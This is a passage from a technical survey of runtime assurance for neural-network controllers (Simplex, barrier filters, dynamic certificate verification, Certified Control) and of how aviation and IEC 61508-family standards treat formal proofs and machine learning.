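The oldest form of runtime assurance is the Simplex arrangement. It has an untrusted main controller, a trusted backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. The engineer first finds a set of states that the backup never leaves. At each time step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses the model to predict the next state under that command.
3. If the predicted state is in the backup's safe set, the command goes to the motor.
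4. Otherwise the backup's command goes to the motor instead.

For the pendulum, the backup can be u = −v and the safe set the states with E at most 0.5. Suppose the controller acts every 0.1 units of time, and a neural network proposes a push of 1 as the rod passes the bottom at speed 0.95. The push would raise the energy from 0.45 to 0.55, so the monitor rejects it and the motor applies the backup's push of −0.95 instead. This works for any network, so replacing the network doesn't require a new proof. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777, which pairs a complex main controller with a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

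For many machines, nobody can write down a large safe set as a formula. Instead, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that it brings the machine to a small set of known safe states without breaking a limit. Suppose the pendulum must stay within 60 degrees of hanging. A rod passing the bottom at speed 1.2 has too much energy for the formula-based monitor, but a simulation shows that the backup stops it at about 39 degrees. Simulation therefore gives the main controller more freedom, but it also depends more heavily on the model, and its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

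The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters uses simulation in this way, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. It repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft levels its wings and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. If the predicted path comes too close to the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

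Its designers ranked avoiding harm and avoiding interference above preventing collisions. This order makes sense for a safety system that pilots can switch off, and one pilot said that a single false activation would probably make them do so. To decide when the system should act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers set the system to activate less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which recovery is possible.

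### The barrier filter

Simplex replaces the whole command, which can make a machine jerk back and forth between its two controllers. A barrier filter instead changes the command as little as possible. At every step, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the available command closest to the proposed one that satisfies h' ≥ −αh, where h is a control barrier function.

For the pendulum, h = ½ − E is a suitable barrier around the hanging position. A command u changes the energy at the rate vu, so with α = 1 the condition is

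vu ≤ ½ − E

If the rod passes the bottom at speed 0.95 and the network outputs a push of 1, the filter reduces the push to 0.05, whereas Simplex would brake at 0.95. It leaves braking commands unchanged. A permitted command always exists, however weak the motor, because u = 0 satisfies the condition at every state in the safe set.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets anyone run code on its robots over the internet. Barrier filters stop the robots from colliding, so the staff don't have to verify each user's program.

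The filter's proof assumes continuous updates to the command, but real controllers hold each command for a short time. Suppose the rod has just started to fall back from the end of its swing, with energy 0.499 and speed 0.001. The filter allows a full push of 1 in the direction of motion, because at that speed the push adds energy at a rate of only 0.001. If the motor holds the push for 0.1 units of time, the rod speeds up and its energy reaches 0.508, above the limit. A monitor that predicts the state at the end of the interval would reject this push. A filter can avoid the problem by keeping a margin large enough for the longest time between updates.

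### Verifying a certificate as the machine moves

A neural-network barrier may be too large to verify over its whole domain. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check it only around the states the machine is about to visit. The number of grid points needed to cover a whole domain grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but the number needed to cover a single path does not.

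At each step, the monitor takes the current state and the known limits on commands, and computes a region containing every state the machine could reach within a set time. It needs no access to the controller. If the region contains no unsafe states, the machine continues. If the region contains any, the monitor checks the barrier's conditions along the part of the barrier's edge inside the region. A ReLU network divides the states into pieces and is linear on each one, so the monitor can check one piece at a time, then move to its neighbours. If a condition fails on any piece, a backup can take over.

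Henzinger and colleagues prove that the warning always comes early enough if every check finishes before the next measurement and looks ahead at least two measurement intervals plus the time the backup needs.

They tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. They used barrier networks of four sizes and 323 random starting states:

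| Barrier network | Conventional verification | Runs with violations, looking 4 seconds ahead | Runs with violations, looking 20 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid, after 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

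The third network is the best argument for the method, because the monitor found faults in a certificate for which the conventional verifier had returned no result. A violation means only that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could have gone, not that the satellite would have become unsafe. Looking further ahead takes in more places where the certificate fails.

The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, but the theorem requires every check to finish in time, which an average doesn't establish. Henzinger and colleagues point out that checks take longer near the edge of the certified region, where there are more pieces to examine. A backup may also act too late if the machine is already close to that edge.

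### A time budget for delayed commands

A controller may need to check how long its current command will remain safe. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) gives the example of a car's cruise control that needs 20 milliseconds to compute and verify a new command, when the certificate for the current one holds for only 19 more. A program that checks only whether the car is safe now would not detect the problem.

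Malik's method converts a certificate into a time budget. Suppose the machine is safe while h is positive, and h can fall no faster than a known rate r(h). The time left is then at least

∫₀ʰ ds/r(s)

An engineer works out this formula in advance, so the machine only has to insert the current value of h.

For the pendulum, let h = ½ − E, where E is its energy. While E is at most ½, the speed is at most 1, so a motor limited to 1 can add energy at a rate of at most 1. E therefore takes at least h units of time to reach the limit of ½, whatever command the motor is holding. If the energy is 0.3, that time is at least 0.2 units.

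Suppose a new command takes up to 0.1 time units to compute, and the controller measures the state every 0.02. Malik's rule starts the computation when the budget falls to 0.14, the maximum computing time plus two measurement intervals. This happens at energy 0.36. The backup takes over if no new command has arrived when the budget is down to one interval, at energy 0.48. The proof assumes that computing time has a known upper limit, that the switch to the backup is instantaneous, and that the backup is safe from every state where the switch can happen.

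Malik tested the method on a simulated car following another, with computing times from 10 to 100 milliseconds and measurement intervals from 5 to 50 milliseconds. Two simpler rules, which waited until the gap between the cars reached a fixed threshold, broke the safety limit in every setting. The time budget kept the car within the limit in every setting, as did a rule that simulated the cars' motion at every measurement. Evaluating the budget took 2 microseconds, compared with 121 for the simulation. Recomputing the command at regular intervals was also safe, but in most settings it caused hundreds of unnecessary computations.

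These tests provide little evidence about switching from one command to the next. In four of the six settings reported, the budget never fell low enough to trigger a new computation, and in the other two it did so only three and eight times.

The car's budget also depends on its closing speed falling as the gap shrinks. The formula allows 0.5 seconds when the gap is 3 metres above the safety threshold, where the assumed limit on the closing speed is 8 metres per second. But a car that kept closing at that speed would cover the 3 metres in 0.375 seconds. Malik leaves it to the controller's design to ensure that the closing speed falls, so someone has to prove that the controller slows the car in time, even if the car ahead brakes hard.

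### Errors that the monitor shares

The main objection to runtime assurance is that the monitor has the same weaknesses as the controller it checks. The neural network no longer has to be reliable, but the monitor and backup still need an accurate model, good measurements, timely commands and a strong enough motor. If the pendulum's speed sensor reads 10% low, a monitor that should limit the speed to 1 allows 1.11. When the main controller uses the same sensor, one fault affects both.

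One response is to give the monitor bounds on its errors, as the robust methods above do for model and measurement error. This works if the errors stay within the bounds, but wide bounds can shrink the safe set until the backup takes over most of the time.

Software can also check the monitor's inputs for missing signals and readings outside a plausible range. The F-16 system doesn't activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a wrong attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. This leaves the pilot without protection until the fault clears.

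Hobbs and colleagues also ask how to verify the monitor itself, since a second monitor watching the first would need checking too. They recommend keeping the monitor, the backup and the switch simple enough for engineers to verify separately, stating in each part's proof what they assume about the others. ASTM International has published a standard for runtime assurance on uncrewed aircraft that builds on this arrangement. Because a monitor adds components that can fail, Hobbs and colleagues advise against one if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

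### Evidence with every command

For self-driving cars, sensing is the hardest part of the objection to answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that Simplex duplicates the controller but not the perception software, which turns sensor readings into a description of the road. If that software fails to detect a pedestrian, the backup controller will not brake for them either.

Giving the monitor its own simple perception software doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor that is small enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary and still prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. These aims conflict in snow, for example. A laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures distance by timing reflected light, and snowflakes reflect that light too. A simple monitor that brakes for a few nearby reflections would stop for snow, while one that ignores them might miss a motorcycle.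 Telling snow from a motorcycle takes complex software, which is hard to verify.

In Certified Control, the alternative from Jackson and colleagues, the main controller has to submit evidence with each proposed action. They call this evidence a certificate, although it is data about one moment rather than a proof about all states. It contains the action, a selection of sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to submit but can't alter or invent any.

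To continue straight ahead, for example, the controller submits laser readings from across the lane. Each reading shows that nothing blocks the line between the scanner and the point of reflection. The monitor checks that:

- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away
- the points reach all four edges of the lane's cross-section
- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set size.

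If all three hold, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. The controller may leave out reflections that it attributes to snow, because the remaining points still have to cover the lane. If it leaves out a real obstacle, the gap is too large and the monitor rejects the action. Safety therefore doesn't depend on the complex code that decides what is snow.

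Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with paper confetti as snow. The monitor accepted the evidence when the road behind the confetti was clear. When they altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the evidence. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. They proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used a solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. These results show that a small program can check the output of a much larger one, but a few trials with a model car don't establish how often the method would work in traffic.

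The monitor still depends on the sensors and brakes, and its guarantee doesn't cover tall, thin obstacles such as a pole. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

The controller has to supply a justification for every action, so a fault in it can trigger the backup even when the road is clear. This is harmless for the pendulum, because braking is safe in every state. But a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause the kind of collision the monitor is supposed to prevent, so engineers also have to show that the intervention is safe.

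## When aviation requires formal evidence

An aircraft maker needs an aviation authority's approval before it can sell a new type of aircraft. In the United States that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). An authority can treat formal evidence in three ways:

- It requires a proof, so no application succeeds without one.
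- It accepts a proof as a substitute, having stated in advance which other evidence the proof can replace and on what conditions.
- It merely permits a proof, so the applicant may submit one with no assurance that it will replace a single test.

Both authorities accept formal proof as a substitute for some testing of conventional software, but so far they have only permitted its use for neural networks.

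### How severity sets the software level

Aviation law sets safety requirements according to the harm a failure could do. The US rule on systems in large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can show such a rate by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Software also doesn't wear out at random, because a faulty program fails every time it receives the input that triggers the fault. Authorities therefore look at how a company developed and checked its software, and expect more rigour where a failure could do more harm.

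The standard for this is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. A safety assessment of the aircraft first establishes the worst effect that a software failure could have. That effect sets the software's level, and the level sets the number of objectives, the points that the applicant has to demonstrate:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
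|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statements, decisions and the conditions within them |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor: slightly heavier workload or some inconvenience | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

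The level depends on what the software is for. If the pendulum's controller moved a tail surface that could crash the aircraft, it would be Level A. The same code might be Level D in a device that only advises the pilot.

The law doesn't name DO-178C. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that each authority accepts the standard as a means of compliance through its own guidance. An applicant may propose another means, but must persuade the authority that it is as good.

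### What structural coverage measures

Under DO-178C, engineers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code. Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests run. If the tests never run some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

Suppose a monitor for the pendulum uses the backup command if the energy is above 0.5 or the sensor has failed. One test with energy 0.6 and a working sensor runs every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B also requires a test in which the monitor does not use the backup command, such as energy 0.3 with a working sensor. Both tests would pass even if the sensor check never worked. Level A therefore requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which a third test with energy 0.3 and a failed sensor provides.

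These three tests satisfy the strictest coverage measure, but a program with 0.55 mistyped for 0.5 would pass all of them. DO-178C also calls for tests at the limits of each range, which would probably catch this mistake, but the coverage figure would be 100% with or without them. That figure counts the parts of the program that the tests exercise, whereas a certificate covers states of the machine.

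### When a proof can replace tests

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, sets the conditions under which formal analysis can replace some of this testing. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning. The applicant must justify the claim that the method is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true. The applicant must also state and justify every assumption, for example about the range of the input data or the behaviour of the processor.

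A proof that meets these conditions can replace tests of whether the code satisfies its requirements. There may then be no tests whose structural coverage can be measured, so the applicant has to achieve the purpose of that measurement by other means. These include showing that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unused parts. Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs for the A380 before DO-333 existed.

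The applicant must always run some tests on the real hardware. Engineers usually prove properties of source code, but the aircraft runs compiled code on a particular processor, so the applicant must also show that compilation preserved the property or analyse the compiled code directly. DO-333's condition on assumptions should expose faults like storing the pendulum speed in a single byte, because the applicant would have to write down and justify the range of speeds the variable can hold.

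The applicant may also have to qualify the software that produces or checks a proof, which means showing that it is reliable enough for the job. A tool in aviation generally needs qualification if engineers rely on its output without checking it. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-based tools, which may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A network or language model that proposes a Lyapunov function could therefore stay unqualified if a verifier checks every condition, but the applicant would then have to qualify the verifier or check its answers.

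DO-333 applies only from the software requirements downwards. An applicant can use it to prove that the code outputs −v for every measured speed, but whether the command u = −v brings the rod to rest depends on the physical system. Engineers establish that earlier, when they choose the control law, and that is when they would use a Lyapunov function or a contraction metric. An energy certificate for the pendulum would therefore not replace any of the software tests, even under DO-333.

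### Why a single test can cover a whole network

A neural network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and every input runs the same lines. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore reach 100% structural coverage.

The faulty pendulum network described earlier outputs u = 0.05 − v. A test at speed 1 runs the whole formula and returns −0.95, which correctly brakes the rod. The formula contains no decisions, so this one test meets even the coverage requirement for Level A. The test misses the fault, which affects speeds between 0 and 0.05, because the fault lies in the number 0.05 that training chose, and structural coverage doesn't examine numerical values.

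A stricter measure could count the combinations of active ReLUs that the tests have covered. Even a small network has far too many combinations to test, and it can also be wrong for only some of the inputs that activate the same combination.

Other parts of DO-178C are too hard for a network to meet. The standard expects engineers to trace the code back to requirements, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. For most networks, the intended behaviour is also defined only by a set of examples, so engineers have no complete written requirement from which to derive tests. The pendulum is unusual because its requirement, "the motor never adds energy", is short and exact. For a network that recognises runways in camera images, an engineer can't write a formula for what a runway looks like.

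### EASA's proposals for machine learning

EASA has set out its expectations in a series of concept papers, which guide applicants until binding rules exist. Their central idea is learning assurance, a set of planned activities to find and correct errors in the data and training, and to show that the network performs well enough on new inputs. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, the objectives include choosing performance measures, testing on independent data, showing robustness to disturbed inputs, and giving numerical bounds on how well the network generalises. An applicant would normally meet the last objective by combining extensive testing with theory. A statistical bound such as the one from 2,995 runs without a failure is close to what this objective requires, and a proof for every state would go beyond it.

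According to the same paper, EASA is exploring methods including runtime monitors and formal analysis of networks as acceptable evidence. Proofs about networks have less standing than DO-333 gives to proofs about conventional code, because EASA hasn't said which tests a proof about a network could replace.

The concept papers also require an operational design domain for the network itself. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls this domain a key part of the developer's argument because it also guides the developer's data collection. A formal certificate would have to cover the whole domain to support a claim about it. An applicant whose certificate covers less could narrow the domain to match, but would then have to show that the machine stays inside it.

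EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but the comment period ran until March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments and that a second proposal was still to come. The second proposal is due to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation and, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, will connect it to the existing aviation regulations. The first proposal therefore doesn't yet bind applicants.

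The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. According to a secondary account, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the proposal's exclusions include systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in operation. The account gives a fully autonomous flight controller as an example of an excluded system. It comes from a drone blog, so it isn't authoritative on the exact wording, but the exclusions fit EASA's earlier position. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially refusing networks in Level A or B items and accepting only those trained offline by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples.

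EASA treats robustness as part of AI assurance. Its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities lists robustness testing alongside verification and performance monitoring, and suggests asking whether an applicant's evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper doesn't mention formal proof. Werner notes that EASA sets the objectives but that no regulatory guidelines exist on the tools and methods for meeting them. Applicants may use a verifier, but they have to negotiate how much its results count as evidence.

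In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for a ten-week consultation. It would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. The addition of reinforcement learning matters here because engineers often use it to train controllers.

### The joint standard for machine learning

Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, has been working on a machine-learning standard for use alongside DO-178C. The standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If the European and US aviation authorities both accept it, an applicant could follow one process for both.

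ARP6983 / ED-324 still appears to be unpublished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target. SAE's first ballot had brought in about 1,800 comments, and a second was planned for March 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, for June 2027.

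The August 2025 draft of the first issue can be used only for networks that the safety assessment places at Level C or lower. It covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment, which excludes systems that learn in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

Most of the controllers that researchers certify would fall outside this scope. Mandal and colleagues trained their spacecraft controller by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained their drone controller to satisfy a contraction condition rather than to reproduce labelled examples, so it isn't supervised learning in the usual sense either. A controller that could crash an aircraft by itself would also be above Level C, regardless of its training method or the quality of its proof.

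The draft treats the network in flight as ordinary software, so the existing software and hardware standards still apply once it is on the aircraft. The new process fills the gap between the system's requirements and the finished code. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that, as part of this process, the applicant must show that the network on the aircraft still performs like the trained network. Teams usually train on powerful computers with different software, so the two can differ in small ways, and DO-178C alone doesn't cover that comparison. A formal certificate for the trained network also depends on this step.

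### The FAA's case-by-case route

EASA began with general guidance, whereas the FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA keeps existing processes wherever they work and introduces neural networks first in functions where a failure does little harm. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation. Initial approvals cover only learned AI.

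An applicant with new technology can agree with the FAA on a method of compliance in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, did this for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function because it is low-risk (Level D) and the pilot can ignore its advice. The company described the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the FAA did not relax its requirements just because the network was only part of a larger software product.

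The case shows that an applicant can get a network through existing processes, but it's a weak precedent for a controller. Level D requires no structural coverage, so Collins didn't have to solve the problem that makes networks hardest to certify at higher levels. The function also only advises a person and doesn't move anything itself.

The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the draft concentrates on the development process, while the FAA wants to evaluate the network that will actually fly. In meetings with industry it has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements:

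- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected ones
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error in use
- confidence in each output, as a statistical measure
- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the permitted inputs.

A verifier could help most with sensitivity, by proving a limit on how much the output can change for every input in a range, and with the check on behaviour inside the domain. Expected error and confidence are statistical by definition, so a proof about all cases could not replace measuring them. The FAA's list also treats the network as an isolated component. None of its six items covers how the aircraft moves in response to the network's commands, which is what a Lyapunov function or a contraction metric describes.

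*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report from June 2026, suggests that these questions are still open. It evaluates current verification methods, runtime assurance and contingency plans, and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. Its research ended in September 2024, so it doesn't reflect later work on ED-324.

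### Runtime assurance under ASTM F3269

Designers can avoid the difficulty of certifying a network by giving the safety task to other components. ASTM International's practice F3269 describes this approach, called runtime assurance, for aircraft systems that contain a function too complex to verify fully. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must have the level of assurance that the hazard requires, but the complex function can have less. The first edition, from 2017, covered uncrewed aircraft, and the 2021 edition widened the scope to aircraft systems in general.

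For the pendulum, the neural network could be Level D if a Level A monitor keeps the energy below 0.5 by switching to braking when necessary. The monitor is a few lines of conventional code with a written requirement, so DO-178C is easy to apply, and the applicant could use DO-333 to replace some of the monitor's tests with proofs. A barrier certificate would justify the threshold of 0.5. However, F3269 describes an architecture and lets the applicant choose how to show that the recovery function works, for example with a barrier function, simulation or flight tests.

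F3269 is a voluntary practice, so it counts towards approval only where an authority accepts it for the product in question. It may also help less in Europe than its design suggests. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a network's assurance level just because the network is one part of a larger system. An applicant would need to show that the monitor is independent of the network, and even then EASA might not grant the lower level. If the monitor and the network shared a speed sensor, that would be an obvious objection to the claim of independence.

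### An early trial of formal methods

A joint study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, published in April 2023, tested whether formal methods could support learning assurance. It used a deep neural network that estimates the remaining working life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods, with supporting statistics, could help assess data quality and check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour against objectives in EASA's concept paper.

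"Stability" here, unlike in Lyapunov's work, is a property of the network alone. A small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output. For the pendulum, an error of 0.1 in the measured speed v changes the command by 0.1 whether the controller is u = −v or u = +v, so both controllers are equally stable in this sense. But u = −v brings the rod to rest, while u = +v drives it into ever larger swings. An applicant could therefore prove that a network meets a stability objective of this kind without proving anything about the stability of the closed loop.

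Choosing a bearing estimator avoided that question, because its output doesn't affect the aircraft's motion. EASA and Collins Aerospace also found that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger networks with many inputs. Their results went into a two-year European project on approving machine learning, with Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA has since published the project's final report. Verifiers have improved since 2023, as the ten-variable drone shows, so the study is better evidence of EASA's interest than of what the tools can do now.

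### Whether any rule names a certificate

None of these rules, standards or proposals requires a Lyapunov function, a contraction metric or a formal proof by name. DO-333 comes closest, but it only offers proof as an alternative to tests. None of them required the proof that Jeannin and colleagues produced for ACAS X.

Aviation law sometimes requires the property that a certificate would establish. Another US rule for large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.181, requires short-period oscillations, the quick nodding that follows a disturbance, to be "heavily damped". The pendulum's certificate W is evidence of this kind of behaviour because it bounds how fast the motion dies away. But the rule doesn't require applicants to use any particular mathematics. Engineers can disturb an aircraft in flight and measure how quickly the oscillation fades, and a proof about a model could not replace that measurement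 if the model were wrong.

This leaves little regulatory reason to produce a certificate for a learned controller. At Levels C and D, where the authorities are preparing to allow networks, applicants can expect to rely mainly on data, tests and statistics. A proof would add the most at Levels A and B, where a single undetected fault could kill people and testing alone would take an impossible number of tests. But neither EASA's initial guidance nor the first issue of ED-324 gives networks a route to approval at those levels, even with a proof.

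## When machinery, road, rail and medical rules require formal evidence

Outside aviation, many rules for safety software draw on IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers electrical and programmable systems that keep equipment safe, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system. Its tables list formal proof and how strongly the standard recommends it.

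### Safety integrity levels

A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular danger arises. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how much it has to reduce the risk. Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward, in *The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal*, set out the limits:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
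|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

Suppose a machine would injure someone once in 10 years without protection, and its owner can accept one injury in 5,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which corresponds to SIL 2.

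As in aviation, testing alone can't establish the highest safety integrity levels (SILs). *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) estimates that SIL 4 would require 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 34,000 years. IEC 61508 therefore lists techniques that software developers should use at each level.

### Reading the technique tables

Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, explains what each grade in the tables requires of a developer. A developer must use a mandatory technique and cannot substitute another. A developer may leave out a "highly recommended" technique, but has to explain why. A "recommended" technique may be replaced with another of similar strength without explanation. A dash means that there is no recommendation for or against the technique, and a developer who uses a "not recommended" technique should justify it.

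Hennell and colleagues reproduce the grades for checking code from the 1998 edition:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | No position | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Probabilistic testing | No position | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
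| Dynamic analysis and testing | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Even at SIL 4, a developer can omit formal proof with a good enough reason. For example, if a function has eight on-off inputs and no memory, a tester can try all 256 combinations, and a proof would add little. Formal methods are even easier to avoid in hardware design. Lundteigen's version of the table lists them as one of six options, alongside checklists and simulation, and the developer has to pick at least one.

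The 2010 edition follows a similar pattern for writing requirements. At SIL 4, The 61508 Association's checklist for assessors (2023) calls for evidence that the developer used a formal method to specify the safety function. At SIL 3, it allows semi-formal methods like precisely defined state diagrams. But it also calls for a quantitative check that the specification is complete, such as an exhaustive analysis of all states.

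IEC's technical specification TS 61508-3-2, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), uses "formal methods" broadly to mean mathematical and logical techniques for specifying, designing and checking software. It introduces the "assurance point", which consists of two pieces of software or documentation and a provable property relating them. For the pendulum, the two pieces could be the requirement "the motor never adds energy" and the controller's code, and the property would be that the code's command u satisfies v·u ≤ 0 at every speed v.

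A Lyapunov function relates the control law to the rod's motion, so it would fit this definition only if the documents included the equations of motion. The 61508 Association's checklist covers that step in another way, by listing control mechanisms as an area for closer inspection and recommending that someone independently validate the use of control theory.

Hennell and colleagues object that the tables add techniques as the level rises without explaining why the faults those techniques find would matter less at lower levels. They propose three methods that should each be able to find every type of fault: static analysis with formal methods, testing with high code coverage, and statistical testing. SIL 2 would require one of them, SIL 3 two and SIL 4 all three. If each method left a failure probability of 1 in 100 and the methods were independent, the combined probability would be 1 in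 a million. But independence is hard to justify because all three methods start from the same requirements, so a wrong requirement could pass all of them.

The second edition, which IEC (2010) published to replace the 1998 original, is in force. According to a catalogue entry, voting on IEC's third edition of the software part closes on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition will clarify the requirements on formal methods throughout the software's life and refer to TS 61508-3-2.

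### What the tables say about AI

The 2010 edition's table on software architecture has a row called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". As Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI at work*, the table makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1. It recommends against the technique at SIL 2 and above.

This row covers only software that corrects faults while a system is running, which *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* connects with dynamic reconfiguration, where the system changes its own structure. The row doesn't rule out a neural network that sets the pendulum's motor command and stays fixed after training, because that network neither corrects faults nor changes the system's structure.

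Other parts of the standard are harder for learned software to meet. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) argues that functional safety standards don't allow requirements that a component meets only with some probability, and that networks trained on finite data therefore can't comply directly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the listed techniques assume careful design determines how software behaves, while the design of a learned model determines only how it learns.

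A verifier partly answers the second objection because it checks the finished network. If it proves that a trained pendulum controller satisfies v·u ≤ 0 throughout the box, the training history no longer matters for that property. This works only for properties that an engineer can write as a formula, which excludes "recognises every pedestrian".

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes replacing fixed tables for AI with assurance cases, structured arguments by developers that the measures they chose are sufficient for their particular system. Assessors could then weigh a proof by how much it contributes to the argument, but they would have to judge every argument individually.

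### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

The main attempt to connect AI with IEC 61508 is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical national edition. Becker and colleagues explain that ISO's technical reports are purely informative, so following TR 5469's guidance is optional.

It sorts AI by how a system uses it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
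|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with or without automatic decisions by the resulting function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it |

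It also has three technology classes. Developers can build and check Class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods are known for Class III. Only Level D allows a system to keep learning during operation.

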